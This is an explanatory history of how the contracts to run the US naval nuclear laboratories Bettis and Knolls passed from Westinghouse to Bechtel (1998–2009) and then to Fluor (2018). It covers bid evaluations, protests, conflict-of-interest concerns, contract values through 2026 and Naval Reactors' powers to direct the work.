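The government offered a pair of contracts to a single company for five years, with an option for five more. It estimated that running Bettis for the ten years would cost about $5 billion, or $6.25 billion with some possible extra work. Bidders competed on a technical proposal of no more than 50 pages and on the fixed fee they would accept. Six companies bid by the deadline of 8 June 1998. Westinghouse bid through a subsidiary, Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, which CBS had incorporated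 twelve days earlier.

The most important criterion was "independent technical judgment". Naval Reactors wanted assurance that Bettis would go on giving it unbiased advice whatever suited the parent company. Each bidder had to describe what its Bettis managers would report to headquarters, what financial targets they would have, and whether their bonuses would depend on the parent's profits or share price. The winner also had to accept the following terms:

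- It had to run Bettis through a separate, wholly owned subsidiary that did no other work.
- It could not transfer any of the subsidiary's shares without the government's approval.
- It had to guarantee the subsidiary's performance.
- It had to limit its own involvement to what its legal duties as owner required.

These terms required much less of a parent company than Rickover had wanted in 1948, when he needed Westinghouse's engineers and manufacturing experience. By 1998 Bettis had its own experienced staff, all of whom would transfer to the winning bidder, and the bidding terms made the separation between the laboratory and its parent a formal requirement.

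Two panels assessed the offers. The first read the technical proposals and rated them, and the second reviewed the ratings, changed two of them and recommended a winner. Their final assessment of the two leading bids was:

| | Bechtel | Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical judgment | Outstanding | Excellent |
| Transition plan | Excellent | Excellent |
| Corporate resources | Excellent | Good |
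| Past performance | Excellent | Excellent |
| Environmental compliance | Outstanding | Excellent |
| Safety and health compliance | Outstanding | Good |
| Overall technical score | 357.25 | 282.75 |
| Fixed fee over ten years | $79 million | $58.4 million |

Bechtel won although it asked for about $20 million more. The second panel argued that the difference was 0.3 per cent of the $6.25 billion the laboratory might cost, and that biased advice from Bettis could lead to far more expensive repairs in shipyards or on ships at sea.

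The pending sale counted against Westinghouse. The company stated in its proposal that a new owner was acquiring it and would honour the Bettis contracts, but did not explain how it could guarantee that the new owner would respect the laboratory's independence. The first panel called this a moderate risk. The panel also found it a major weakness that Westinghouse did not say whether Bettis would have its own board of directors or how such a board would relate to the general manager.

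Westinghouse fell further behind on safety. It reported its injury rates from 1 January 1993 but its fatal accidents only from 9 June 1993, two days after an accident that injured a worker who died a week later. The reviewers regarded the choice of dates as selective reporting.

Bechtel had little experience of running a research laboratory of this size, which the reviewers recorded as a minor weakness, but it received the same rating for past performance as the company that had run Bettis for half a century. The agencies explained that the winner would take over a working organisation, so skill in managing large, complex contracts mattered more than experience of this particular work. That reasoning assumes the staff would stay and Naval Reactors would keep directing them.

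### The protest and the handover

The agencies awarded the contracts to Bechtel on 13 August 1998, and Westinghouse protested to GAO on 28 August and again on 21 September. Among other objections, Westinghouse argued that Bechtel's bonus plan would give the Bettis managers a reason to favour Bechtel's other businesses. Bechtel planned to include them in a company-wide scheme that paid out part of the profits of all the Bechtel companies.

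The agencies had no record of considering that danger when they made their choice, so GAO held a hearing on 6 November and questioned the chairmen of both panels. The chairmen testified that Bechtel would rate the managers on customer satisfaction and technical work, and that the managers could hardly affect the parent's profit because the contract fixed the fee percentage and the government set the estimated costs. Government approval of larger subcontracts and rules on buying from sister companies added protection. GAO accepted this and denied the protests on 4 December.

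GAO reviews only whether an agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, so its ruling does not establish that Bechtel was the better company. The record is good evidence of what the government said it valued, but weaker evidence of what Bechtel's management later did.

Bechtel Bettis, Inc., the new subsidiary, took over in February 1999 under Department of Energy contract DE-AC11-98PN38206, about six months after the award and two months after GAO's ruling. An agency normally has to delay a new contract while GAO considers a protest filed promptly, so the dispute probably explains much of the wait. By comparison, Bechtel planned a four-month transition when the Knolls contract changed hands ten years later.

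Bettis employed more than 2,900 people in Pittsburgh, Idaho Falls and Charleston, South Carolina, when it changed hands, according to Bechtel (1999). Westinghouse had no claim to the site, because the Atomic Energy Commission had used its option to buy it in 1957. In August 1999, an environmental report by Bechtel Bettis (1999) for the Department of Energy described the naval work as still under the "sole technical direction" of the naval programme. Naval Reactors' Pittsburgh field office continued to oversee operations. The report describes the formal arrangement six months into the contract and does not assess whether that control had weakened.

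### When a parent sells and when the government chooses

| | Knolls, 1993 | Knolls, 1995 | Bettis, 1998–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the change | General Electric, by selling | Lockheed and Martin Marietta, by merging | The government, by inviting bids |
| Government's formal say | Consent to the transfer of the contract | Probably none under the contract | Choice of company and of new terms |
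| Could rivals bid? | No | No | Yes, and six companies made offers |
| From announcement or award to takeover | About 5 months | About 6½ months | About 6 months |

When a parent company sells, it picks the buyer and the date. Naval Reactors can consent, refuse, or ask for conditions, but it has no other candidates to compare with the buyer. If it refuses, the laboratory stays with an owner that has announced it wants to leave. Naval Reactors can still wait for the contract to expire and then look for someone else, though at Knolls that might have meant years under a parent company it had not chosen. In the meantime, it keeps the existing contract, including its right to direct the work.

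Holding a competition let Naval Reactors decide much more. It could state what it wanted from a parent company before choosing one, and reject bidders that did not offer it. It also gained a say over later sales, because Bechtel could not transfer shares in the Bettis subsidiary without approval. But it had to choose from the companies that applied, follow the criteria it had published and defend its reasoning when the losing bidder complained.

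That rule did not cover a purchase of the whole parent company, because the parent would still own the subsidiary and no Bettis shares would change hands. Knolls changed ownership this way in the 1995 merger. GAO noted that, because of this gap, the guarantees in Westinghouse's bid did not by themselves fully protect the laboratory's autonomy after a sale of the corporation above it. Bechtel is privately held, which makes such a takeover less likely but still possible.

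### The component buyers that Bechtel kept

Two other organisations changed owner in 1999, but not through a competition for the laboratories. On 29 April Bechtel announced that it had bought CBS's Plant Apparatus Division, with headquarters in Pittsburgh, and its Machinery Apparatus Operation in Schenectady. Both purchased machinery for naval reactors. It is not clear how CBS came to own the Schenectady operation, since that city was General Electric's base. The two became Bechtel Plant Machinery, Inc.

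The laboratories design a reactor plant, and Bechtel Plant Machinery gets it made. According to the company's own description (BPMI, 2017), one department manages the design, manufacture, testing and delivery of the heavy equipment, including the reactor vessels, the steam generators that use reactor heat to make steam, and the mechanisms that move the control rods. It also buys the reactor cores and fuel work and sends staff to the shipyards to help with maintenance. Another department handles valves and pumps.

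From February 1999 to January 2009, Bechtel ran Bettis and bought components for the whole programme, while Lockheed Martin's subsidiary, KAPL, Inc., ran Knolls. Defense Industry Daily lists one round of Navy awards from those years, worth $898.5 million, with $480.7 million for Bechtel Bettis, $279.2 million for Bechtel Plant Machinery and $138.6 million for KAPL. Bechtel's two companies received about 85 per cent of the money.

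This raised a possible conflict of interest, because an engineer at Bettis who found a fault in a pump might be criticising a sister company's work. The subcontracting rules that the agencies had described to GAO covered the laboratory's own purchases, but the Navy paid Bechtel Plant Machinery under separate contracts. The problem predated Bechtel, since Westinghouse had also run both a laboratory and a component division. The awards are not evidence that the conflict ever distorted a technical decision.

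The Navy has bought these services from Bechtel without rival bids. In November 2011 it awarded a component contract worth up to $1.3 billion, which HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists as a sole-source award with one bid. For a later $605.2 million contract, the Navy considered only Bechtel Plant Machinery because it judged that no other company could meet the requirements, according to Design World's *DoD Awards $600M Contract for Nuclear Propulsion Mechanisms*.

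Bechtel kept its component business after losing Bettis and Knolls to Fluor in 2018. In May 2018, two months before the government announced that it had chosen Fluor, Bechtel received two more component awards together worth over $250 million, according to Defense Industry Daily's *The US Navy's Nuclear Propulsion Contracts*. More recently, the Navy gave Bechtel another contract worth about $812.1 million for work in Monroeville, near Pittsburgh, and Schenectady until September 2034. ExecutiveBiz reports that the Navy immediately committed $488.7 million of that from its shipbuilding funds for fiscal year 2026.

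The government could replace Bechtel at the laboratories because it owned the sites and the contracts provided for the staff to move to the next operator. Bechtel bought the component divisions outright from CBS, so to put another company in charge of that work, the government would have to persuade Bechtel to sell the business or pay a newcomer to develop the same knowledge of suppliers and equipment.

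## Why were the two contracts combined in 2008, and what stayed separate?

Naval Reactors probably combined the contracts to save money on administration. It published no full explanation, but it made savings from shared services one of the conditions for extending the new operator's contract. Each laboratory kept its own general manager and classes of ship, and at first its own terms of employment. Over the next ten years the operator merged much of the administration, and by 2018 the Navy described the laboratories as a single laboratory with several sites.

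Before the change, each laboratory had one contract with the Department of Energy and one with the Navy, making four in all. Afterwards there were two, and a new Bechtel subsidiary, Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation, held both.

### The competition

The timing suited a joint competition because Bechtel's Bettis contracts were nearing their ten-year limit and the Knolls contracts dated from fiscal year 2000. On 26 February 2008, the Department of Energy and Naval Sea Systems Command announced that one company would run both laboratories, as the journalist George Lobsenz reported. The published contract, the Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2008), lists most of the later dates on its cover page.

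| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2008 | The two agencies announce the joint competition |
| 12 March | The Department of Energy issues solicitation DE-RP11-08PN38002 |
| 13 March and 18 April | It amends the solicitation |
| 27 May | Shafik Haddad, a Bechtel vice-president, signs the company's offer |
| 29 May, noon | Deadline for offers |
| 18 September | The government chooses Bechtel, and the handover begins |
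| 1 February 2009 | Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation takes charge of both laboratories |

Bidders had eleven weeks to write their offers, and the government took sixteen weeks to choose. In its notice of the Navy contract, which appears in DefenseMirror's *Bechtel awarded a contract for Naval Nuclear Propulsion work* (2008), the Pentagon reported three offers but named only the winner. Lockheed Martin had the most obvious reason to bid, since its subsidiary already ran Knolls, but neither the company nor the government seems to have confirmed that it did. Six companies had bid for Bettis alone ten years earlier. The size of the joint contract may have discouraged some companies from bidding.

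Apparently nobody protested, and the handover finished on the planned date. On 30 January 2009 the Department of Energy activated the operating part of the contract and raised the money committed to it from $250,000 to $62.6 million. In September 2008, the same month the department awarded this contract, a team led by Lockheed Martin was told it had won a $3.06 billion support contract at Hanford, the plutonium site that General Electric had once run. A competitor protested, and the department did not settle the matter until the following April, according to Lockheed Martin (2009).

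The public knows how Bechtel and Westinghouse scored in the competition for Bettis only because of the ruling on the 1998 protest. There is no such ruling for 2008, so the public cannot see how Bechtel compared with the other two bidders or how much its nine years at Bettis counted.

### Six billion dollars or nearly ten?

Bechtel valued the two contracts at $6 billion over the first five years, while the Pentagon valued the Navy contract alone, with every option included, at $9.72 billion. Garrun reported both figures in Army Technology.

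The extra years do not fully explain the gap. At Bechtel's rate, both contracts together would cost about $12 billion over ten years. If the Navy contract accounted for $9.72 billion of that, only about $2.3 billion would remain for the Department of Energy's contract. Yet the Department of Energy (2015) valued the first five years of its contract at $4.21 billion.

The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon's figure was a ceiling that allowed for optional extra work as well as optional years. In the 1998 competition, possible extra work had similarly raised the ten-year estimate for Bettis by a quarter. Bechtel's $6 billion is probably a better guide to what the company expected in 2008, though even that may have been low, because the department's side of the work grew quickly. The contract's estimated cost was $487 million for the eight months of operation in fiscal year 2009 and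 more than $1 billion for fiscal year 2012.

The Pentagon's notice also put 55 per cent of the Navy work in Pittsburgh, 30 per cent in Schenectady and 15 per cent in Idaho. Bettis ran the Idaho site at the time, so Bechtel already had the locations that would do about 70 per cent of the Navy work, and the award added Schenectady.

### Schenectady and Pittsburgh

The trade press treated the award mainly as good news for Bechtel. Defense Daily's *DoE Consolidates Bettis, Knoll Contracts Under Bechtel* called it a "double win". There is little record of how people in either city reacted. People in Pittsburgh had less reason to react, because the Bettis staff were moving from one Bechtel subsidiary to another.

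While Eliot Spitzer was governor of New York, between January 2007 and March 2008, Bechtel planned to close the downtown Schenectady office of Bechtel Plant Machinery, which had 290 employees. After negotiations with the state's senators, the governor and local officials, Bechtel agreed to keep 130 of them there, according to Schenectady Metroplex, a local development authority. About 70 jobs would probably move to the Pittsburgh area. The rest of the staff would retire or could interview for jobs at Knolls.

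In its award announcement, *Bechtel Marine Propulsion Selected to Manage Bettis and Knolls (KAPL) Atomic Power* (2008), NNSA said the whole incumbent workforce would transfer at current pay and benefits, there would be no staff cuts, and both sites would stay open. NNSA counted more than 6,100 staff in total at the two laboratories at about that time.

### The reason in the small print

NNSA did not explain in the announcement why it wanted one operator. The closest thing to a reason is in a December 2008 change to the contract, which the Department of Energy later put online as *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2017). Under that change, the government would consider "realization of projected enterprise shared services cost savings", along with acceptable technical, administrative and cost performance, before extending the contract for a second five years.

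Shared services usually means doing work such as payroll, purchasing and recruitment once for several sites. Bettis, Knolls and Bechtel Plant Machinery had already begun to share some of this work while Lockheed Martin still owned the operator of Knolls. In its bid, Bechtel referred to "ongoing" savings initiatives among the three and argued that these initiatives would go faster without corporate barriers.

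Recruitment is the clearest example of work the two laboratories duplicated. In the first five months of fiscal year 2008, Bettis held 18 career fairs and 24 rounds of campus interviews at 28 colleges. One of the colleges was Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, a short drive from Knolls, which had its own recruiters. Bechtel proposed to recruit for both laboratories under one name.

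It is hard to tell whether the contract produced the expected savings. The government extended it, and Bechtel stayed until 2018, but savings were only one factor in that decision. The department's estimated cost rose from $761 million for fiscal year 2010 to $1.04 billion for 2012, then fell to $964 million for 2015. Those totals depend far more on how much work Naval Reactors ordered than on administrative costs such as running a payroll office.

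### What "complete technical independence" covered

NNSA promised in the announcement that the laboratories would "continue to operate with complete technical independence". As in the 1998 competition, this meant independence from the parent company's interests. It could also mean independence from the other laboratory, so that Naval Reactors would still get two separate opinions. Bechtel addressed both kinds of independence in its management plan, which the department made part of the contract as Attachment 9.

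The rules about the parent company were detailed. Bechtel had kept a corporate rule called Policy 106 since it took over Bettis, and it now extended the rule to Knolls:

- No other part of Bechtel could recruit laboratory staff without a general manager's written permission, and Bechtel kept their names out of its personnel databases.
- Nobody elsewhere in Bechtel could review the laboratories' technical work or budgets unless a general manager asked for it in writing.
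- Bechtel had to abandon a bid for other work if the general managers judged that winning it would harm the laboratories' independence.
- The operator would send the parent company one standard financial report each quarter and little else.

That last rule still allowed the parent company to know a good deal about what went on at its laboratories. The same plan has a table of twenty kinds of information that Bettis was already passing to Bechtel, including safety incidents, lawsuits, labour grievances and press stories. The contracting officer had approved the list, and most of it is what any owner would need to know.

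Bechtel offered much less to keep the laboratories independent of each other. It kept both organisations "intact and separate", with Morgan Smith as general manager of Bettis and Mike Quinn of Knolls, jobs they had held before the award. Each reported to Tom Hash, the chairman of the operator's board, which normally met once a year. Neither sat on the board. No counterpart to Policy 106 limited what one laboratory, or the chairman they shared, could do about the other's technical advice.

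The bonus plan gave the managers, Smith and Quinn, a reason to work together. In setting their bonuses, Bechtel would consider how well the laboratories cooperated on savings and on joint systems for budgets, priorities and reporting. Bechtel also required that cooperation not endanger "the independent technical judgment of either Laboratory". That condition is sensible but sometimes hard to apply, because laboratories that rank their work through one joint system have to agree on which test comes first, and that is partly an engineering question.

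Naval Reactors had some protection that did not depend on trusting Bechtel. It approved bonuses and budgets, and its own engineers heard directly from both laboratories.

### Who designed what

Combining the contracts did not change how design work was divided between the laboratories. Neither the management plan nor the statement of work in the contract assigns a class of ship to a laboratory. The statement of work lists one set of functions for all the sites, from reactor physics to valve engineering, and the Department of Energy designates the programmes under it in writing from time to time. Naval Reactors could therefore move a project from Bettis to Knolls without renegotiating the contract, and the operator had no right to refuse.

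In practice, the laboratories continued to divide their work by class of ship, so they did not produce rival designs for the same ship. Their independence meant only that each could advise Naval Reactors about its own plants, and comment on the other's, without first agreeing on a shared position. How often Naval Reactors asked one laboratory to check the other's work is not public.

### From two laboratories to "One Company"

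The merger of the non-engineering work is easier to follow, because the operator had to write a diversity plan every year and the department attached the plans to the contract. The plans cover recruitment, training and community work, and their wording changes from year to year.

In May 2009 the operator wrote that "both laboratories" would look for joint initiatives and expected to find many. In the plan for fiscal year 2011, shared strategies for hiring, mentoring and training were in progress. A year later the company had put them into effect for the benefit of "all of BMPC", the operator's initials. In the 2011 plan, the operator credited "all Bettis and KAPL sites" with contributing to the fleet's 142 million miles of safe steaming. In the 2012 plan, it credited the same 142 million miles to "all BMPC sites". By fiscal year 2015 the operator was writing "We are One Company".

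The contract changed in the same direction. In January 2009 the Department of Energy listed two human resources appendices to the contract, one of 52 pages for Bettis and one of 108 pages for Knolls. The list that NNSA publishes for Fluor's contract has one such appendix. In July 2018 Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA, 2018) referred to Bechtel's "contracts for the NNL", meaning the Naval Nuclear Laboratory.

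Public records show that the laboratories lost most of their separate administration within about ten years. This does not prove that the promise of 2008 failed, since a shared recruitment office does not stop an engineer at Knolls from telling Naval Reactors that Bettis has made a mistake. NNSA had promised two laboratories with complete technical independence. Their technical recommendations would show whether that independence lasted, but the programme does not publish them. People who share a personnel system, a training scheme and a route to promotion may find it harder to contradict one another, or may get to know one another's work better. Nothing published settles which effect was stronger.

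### How two field offices became one

The government merged its own offices before it merged the contracts. Pittsburgh and Schenectady each used to have a Naval Reactors office, which is probably why the old Bettis contract number contained "PN" and the Knolls one "SN". The notice of 26 February 2008 came from a single Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office, whose manager, H. A. Cardinali, signed the award to Bechtel that September.

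The date of the merger is unclear. The contract changes of December 2008 and January 2009 are still on forms headed "Pittsburgh Naval Reactors Office", though Cardinali signed the January one as manager of the merged office. Both offices used the same post office box in West Mifflin, the suburb where Bettis stands, so Knolls now dealt with an office near the other laboratory, at least for contract business. The merged office still exists, and a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, lists a job there.

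With one manager, Naval Reactors could apply the same rules at both laboratories, which Rickover could not count on when the two local managers differed in 1950. But nobody in the field was responsible for only one laboratory any longer. Two local managers could have compared how each company behaved and argued about which was doing better.

One office already supervised both laboratories before the contracts were combined, so having two operators meant that the same government staff handled two sets of approvals, budgets and audits. A single operator probably seemed the natural next step to the people who wrote the solicitation, though they published no account of their reasoning.

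### One operator or two?

The arguments for a single operator are mainly cost and flexibility. One company needs only one set of personnel rules and one purchasing system. Engineers can move between the laboratories without changing employers, and Bechtel said in its plan that common pay and benefits would make it easier to exchange, share or transfer staff. This helps when, for instance, a new submarine design needs people at Knolls while a carrier project at Bettis is winding down. Naval Reactors can also hold one company responsible when a problem involves both sites.

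But Naval Reactors could no longer compare two companies doing similar work at the same time, as Rickover had done to his advantage. From 1999 to 2009 his successors could, in principle, compare Bechtel's costs, safety record and staff turnover with Lockheed Martin's. After that they could still compare Bettis with Knolls, but the same company set many of the policies at both, so a weakness in those policies would show up at both laboratories and might look normal.

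Combining the contracts also meant that the government no longer had a second company that already knew the work. The 2008 competition is the best example of why that mattered. Naval Reactors could give Knolls to Bechtel, whose senior managers and record it knew from the company's nine years at Bettis. But with Bechtel at both laboratories, no other company was running one when the contracts came up again, and the winner, Fluor, had run neither.

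Having a second operator in reserve mattered less by 2008 than in Rickover's day, because the laboratories no longer depended on a parent company for their engineers. A capable outside company could take over, although it would still have to learn how the programme works.

The 2008 award also extended Bettis's possible conflict of interest to Knolls, because one corporation now ran both laboratories and owned the main buyer of components. Hash had chaired the component company's board for nine years when Bechtel named him to chair the laboratories' board as well. Bechtel's management plan listed close coordination with Bechtel Plant Machinery as a benefit of its approach. This coordination probably helped with schedules, but it was a risk to independent advice, which Policy 106 addressed only with a general ban on influencing recommendations for corporate reasons.

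Fluor's arrival in 2018 separated the laboratories from the component business again. Naval Reactors therefore has two large companies working for it, but they do different jobs, so it can't judge one by comparing it with the other. If Fluor performed badly, Naval Reactors would have to either replace it at Bettis, Knolls, Kesselring and Idaho all at once or put up with it at all four.

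## How did Fluor replace Bechtel in 2018, and where does the contract stand now?

Fluor won both laboratory contracts in an open competition against one other company, almost certainly Bechtel. The government chose Fluor on 12 July 2018, and Fluor Marine Propulsion took charge of all the sites on 1 October. The contracts run until 30 September 2028. As of late October 2026, Naval Reactors seems to have announced no plan for choosing the operator after that.

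### A field of two

Bechtel's contracts were due to expire on 30 September 2018. By 20 November 2017 the Navy was amending its notice of the coming competition, according to *Management and Operation of the Naval Nuclear Laboratory* (2017) in SAM Daily, a digest of federal procurement notices. The Department of Energy and the Navy issued a joint solicitation on 2 January 2018, numbered DE-SOL-0011530 and N00024-18-R-2130 respectively. HigherGov (2018) lists a deadline of 2 p.m. on 5 March. The Department of Energy amended its solicitation once, on 14 February, and received Fluor's proposal on the closing day.

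Bidders had about nine weeks to write their offers, two weeks fewer than in 2008. The government then took 18 weeks to choose between two offers, compared with 16 weeks to choose among three in 2008.

The Pentagon announced that it had received two offers for the Navy contract but did not name the losing bidder. NNSA did not say how many bids it received for the Department of Energy contract, but HigherGov's record of that contract, *89233018CNR000004*, also lists two. *Fluor Taking Over Naval Nuclear Laboratory Oct. 1, Under Big New Contracts* (Leone, 2018) reports that a Bechtel spokesperson confirmed the company had competed, so Bechtel was almost certainly the other bidder.

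Six companies had competed in 1998 and three in 2008, but this time only Bechtel and Fluor did, perhaps because Bechtel had by then been in the programme for nearly 20 years. Without Fluor's bid, the government would have had to accept Bechtel's offer or start again with the old contracts about to expire.

### Why the government chose Fluor

The only reason Naval Reactors gave for choosing Fluor was that its contracts were the "best value to the government". In federal purchasing, this phrase means that an agency may weigh quality against price and need not take the cheapest offer. Bechtel had won Bettis in 1998 with a higher fee than Westinghouse's. Naval Reactors did not explain how the two offers compared in 2018, and the government has not published their scores. Crews (2018) reported on the trade site GovConWire that the Pentagon does not give additional information on the naval propulsion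 programme's contracts.

Fluor agreed to accept a low fee, half the maximum allowed. Bechtel's offer is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether the fee decided the competition.

Fluor also had Tom D'Agostino, the president of its government business, who had headed NNSA when it gave both laboratories to Bechtel in 2008. He chaired the new operator's board, and the contract names him as the person answerable to the Department of Energy for the operator's performance. Fluor also told the evaluators that it had managed changeovers at 17 sites over 26 years, 13 of them belonging to the Department of Energy, involving more than 38,000 staff in all. The public record does not show how much weight the evaluators gave these claims.

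### Did Bechtel protest?

Bechtel apparently did not protest. The day after the award, its spokesperson told Leone that the company would "assess our path forward" after its debrief, where an agency explains its decision to a losing bidder. Neither Bechtel nor the government seems to have commented publicly since.

Fluor took over on schedule on 1 October, which also suggests that no one protested the award. GAO has 100 days to rule on a protest, so one filed in late July could have delayed the new contract until early November. Bechtel might have filed a protest and withdrawn it within a few weeks, but no evidence of that has come to light.

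Bechtel contested a similar decision a few years later. NNSA had chosen a team of Fluor and Amentum, another government contractor, to replace Bechtel at two nuclear weapons plants, Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas. According to the trade magazine ENR, teams led by Bechtel and by BWXT, a maker of nuclear components, protested and alleged conflicts of interest. GAO dismissed the protests in January 2022 only because NNSA had agreed to reassess its evaluation, and NNSA would not confirm a new date for the changeover. A similar protest over the naval laboratories would probably have forced Naval Reactors to extend Bechtel's expiring contracts for a time, even though it had decided to replace the company.

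### Eighty-one days

Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Transition Plan* (2018), which became part of the contract, set out a 90-day handover beginning on 1 July. The award came on 12 July, but the takeover date stayed the same, so Fluor had 81 days to complete it.

Fluor planned to prepare as much as possible before it knew whether it had won, including a detailed schedule, draft offer letters and a website for the staff. The main steps after the award were:

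- **Within 24 hours:** offer the job of general manager to Mr Lubinsky, who already held it under Bechtel.
- **Within two days:** ask for a meeting with him and the contracting officer to settle the plan.
- **By week 2:** make offers to the other key managers and start work with staff at the sites.
- **By week 3:** make offers to everyone else.
- **By the end of week 5:** receive the replies, then plan how to fill any gaps.

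Fluor also had to take over the permits, licences, procedures and data that the laboratories needed to operate. Transferring Bechtel's subcontracts required the contracting officer's approval. Mr Dowell, a Fluor manager who had commanded a Navy undersea warfare centre, ran the handover with the general manager. Fluor promised to coordinate every message to the staff with Naval Reactors' field office and the general manager, or get their approval, before sending it.

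Fluor proposed to inspect the laboratories as little as it could before taking over, and it allowed Naval Reactors and the general manager to remove items from its inspection list. One item was a review of how the laboratories handled radioactive tools, asbestos, beryllium and mercury. Such a limited inspection would be reckless in an ordinary business purchase, but the government reimbursed the operator's costs and owned the sites, so it would pay for most problems discovered later.

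The plan records what Fluor intended in March 2018. Fluor took charge on the planned date, but how closely it kept to the weekly schedule is not public.

The 2008–2009 handover, when Bechtel took over Knolls and kept Bettis, was much longer:

| | 2008–2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| From award to takeover | 136 days | 81 days |
| Staff | More than 6,100 | About 7,000 |
| Outgoing operators | Two: Bechtel Bettis and Lockheed Martin's KAPL, Inc. | One: Bechtel Marine Propulsion |
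| New parent's experience of the laboratories | Nine years at Bettis | None |
| General managers | Two, both already in post | One, already in post |
| Contracts | Four old ones became two | Two new ones replaced two old ones |
| First sum for the handover | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Fluor transferred more people than Bechtel had, in three-fifths of the time and without having run either laboratory. But it took over a simpler organisation, whose workforce already had one employer and one general manager. Bechtel had to bring two companies' laboratories under one contract and keep separate personnel terms for each. The Department of Energy also replaced the management and transition plans in December 2008, nearly three months after Bechtel's award.

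But the length of a handover depends on the time available as well as the amount of work. Bechtel planned for about four months in 2008, and nobody has shown that it needed all of that time. In 2018 the handover had to be finished by the time the old contracts expired, so each day the government spent choosing a contractor shortened it by a day.

The $250,000 in the 2018 contract is about $36 per employee, which cannot have covered the whole handover. Fluor planned to use laboratory employees on its handover team, and Bechtel's contracts presumably covered their wages until 30 September. Fluor may have paid other costs itself.

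### What "$30 billion" meant

Naval Reactors announced a total of about $30 billion, the sum of the maximum values of two contracts. The Department of Energy contract was worth up to $17,000,250,000, made up of $250,000 for the handover, $8.5 billion for the five years to September 2023, and $8.5 billion for an optional second five years. HigherGov's *N0002418C2130*, a record of the Navy contract that reproduces the Pentagon's notices, gives $1.22 billion for the initial award and $13.07 billion if the Navy used all its options.

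An option gives the government the right to buy another period of work. The ceiling is the total the contract would reach if the government used every option. Obligated money is what the government has legally committed, and only that money can pay the operator. On the day of the award, the Department of Energy obligated $250,000 and the Navy obligated nothing. The government had ordered about $9.7 billion of work, and the remaining $20 billion or so depended on later decisions.

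The same distinction explains why the Navy could add $2,409,077,590 to Fluor's contract in 2026 but obligate only $597,900 at once, or about 25 cents for every $1,000. Defense Daily's *Fluor Marine Propulsion Wins $2.4 Billion Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contract Mod* reports the addition, which the Navy made on 24 September and the Pentagon announced on 23 October. The $597,900 figure comes from The Vanguard USA, which took it from other news sites' reports of the Pentagon notice. Nearly all of the obligated money was operations and maintenance funding.

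The notice apparently does not state whether the Navy was using its option for fiscal year 2027, but the date suggests that it was. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the Navy has usually bought the next year's work a few weeks earlier:

| Fiscal year of the work | Value | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (first award) | $1.22 billion | None |
| 2020 | $1.07 billion | None |
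| 2021 | $1.12 billion | $6.0 million |
| 2022 | $1.16 billion | $17.3 million |
| 2023 | $1.33 billion | $3.6 million |
| 2024 | $1.36 billion | $12.0 million |
| 2025 | $1.40 billion | $19.0 million |
| 2026 | $2.05 billion | $115.6 million |
| 2027 (probably) | $2.41 billion | $0.6 million |

In September the Navy cannot yet use the next year's appropriation, so it can obligate only what remains from earlier ones. It obligates much more when it changes the contract in the middle of a year. In June 2026 it obligated about 23 per cent of the change at once (Department of War, *Contracts for June 2, 2026*, 2026). So the $597,900 is not a sign that the Navy doubts Fluor or is short of money.

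The ceiling is not a firm limit either. By November 2025 the Navy had raised its ceiling by 47 per cent, to $19.2 billion. It had obligated $13.4 billion, more than the original ten-year maximum, with almost three years left. The Department of Energy had raised its ceiling by 9 per cent, to $18.5 billion. Together the two contracts could reach almost $38 billion, about a quarter more than in 2018, not counting any increases in 2026.

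*Definitive Contract #89233018CNR000004*, from Govly, another contract database, shows that the Department of Energy had committed $14.8 billion by about April 2026. That left $3.7 billion under the contract's ceiling for the period to September 2028. The department had added about $2 billion in the previous seven months, so it may have to raise the ceiling again.

### The extension to 2028

NNSA used its option for the second five years, which extended the Department of Energy contract from 30 September 2023 to 30 September 2028. The Navy contract ends on the same day. The Navy renews its contract each year, so it could formally end it sooner, but ending one contract while the other continued would leave Fluor running the laboratories with half their work unfunded.

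The Department of Energy contract can run for no more than ten years, not counting the handover. To keep Fluor beyond September 2028, the government would have to award it a new contract or formally justify extending the current one without competition.

### What is known about the next competition

The Vanguard USA, citing the news site Defense WarRoom, called the government's approach after September 2028 an open question. The lack of a notice two years ahead is not unusual, since the 2018 solicitation came nine months before the takeover. The same interval would put the next solicitation in January 2028.

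In January 2026 NNSA's second most senior official, Scott Pappano, told a conference that he was "absolutely considering contracting differently", according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*. This is weak evidence that contracting for the naval laboratories will change, because he was speaking about NNSA's contracts in general and also praised parts of the present system.

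Admiral James Caldwell joined Fluor's board on 4 August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Fluor Adds Former Naval Nuclear Propulsion Director To Board*. He directed Naval Reactors from 2015 to January 2024, so his office awarded Fluor the contracts in 2018 and he was still in charge when the extension began. Nothing suggests that the award and his appointment eight years later were connected. But he knows how Naval Reactors judges an operator, which could help Fluor in the next competition, and a losing bidder could cite his appointment in a protest about conflicts of interest.

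Bechtel is the most obvious challenger, since it ran the laboratories until 2018 and still buys the programme's reactor components. If it won, the possible conflict of interest between the laboratories and the component business would return. Without a bid from Bechtel, Naval Reactors would have no alternative to Fluor unless a company new to the programme bid, as Fluor did in 2018.

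## What do the contracts let Naval Reactors decide, whoever the operator is?

Under the Department of Energy contract, Naval Reactors directs all the work and limits budgets and staff numbers. The operator needs the government's permission to hire consultants, publish anything about the work or use laboratory information elsewhere. Each new operator accepts these terms when it signs, so whichever company runs the laboratories after September 2028 will probably take much the same orders as Bechtel and Fluor.

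Bechtel's 2008 contract is the best guide, because the Department of Energy published its statement of work and the text of its special clauses. Fluor's 2018 contract has clauses with the same or similar headings on all the main subjects. The Navy contract covers the same staff in the same buildings and may add other terms.

### Direction of the work

Bechtel had to run the sites according to whatever "directions and instructions" the department thought necessary, as long as they did not conflict with the contract. Where no instruction applied, the company had to use its "best judgment, skill, and care". Naval Reactors could therefore decide almost anything about the laboratories, but its control depended on how many matters its staff had the time and knowledge to give instructions on.

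In a clause called "General Direction and Control", Bechtel acknowledged that Naval Reactors gave technical and administrative direction for all the work and approved it, including the technical work programmes and certain standards, procedures and manuals. Bechtel also agreed to follow any approval and reporting requirements the contracting officer considered appropriate, so the government could add a report or approval step without negotiating first.

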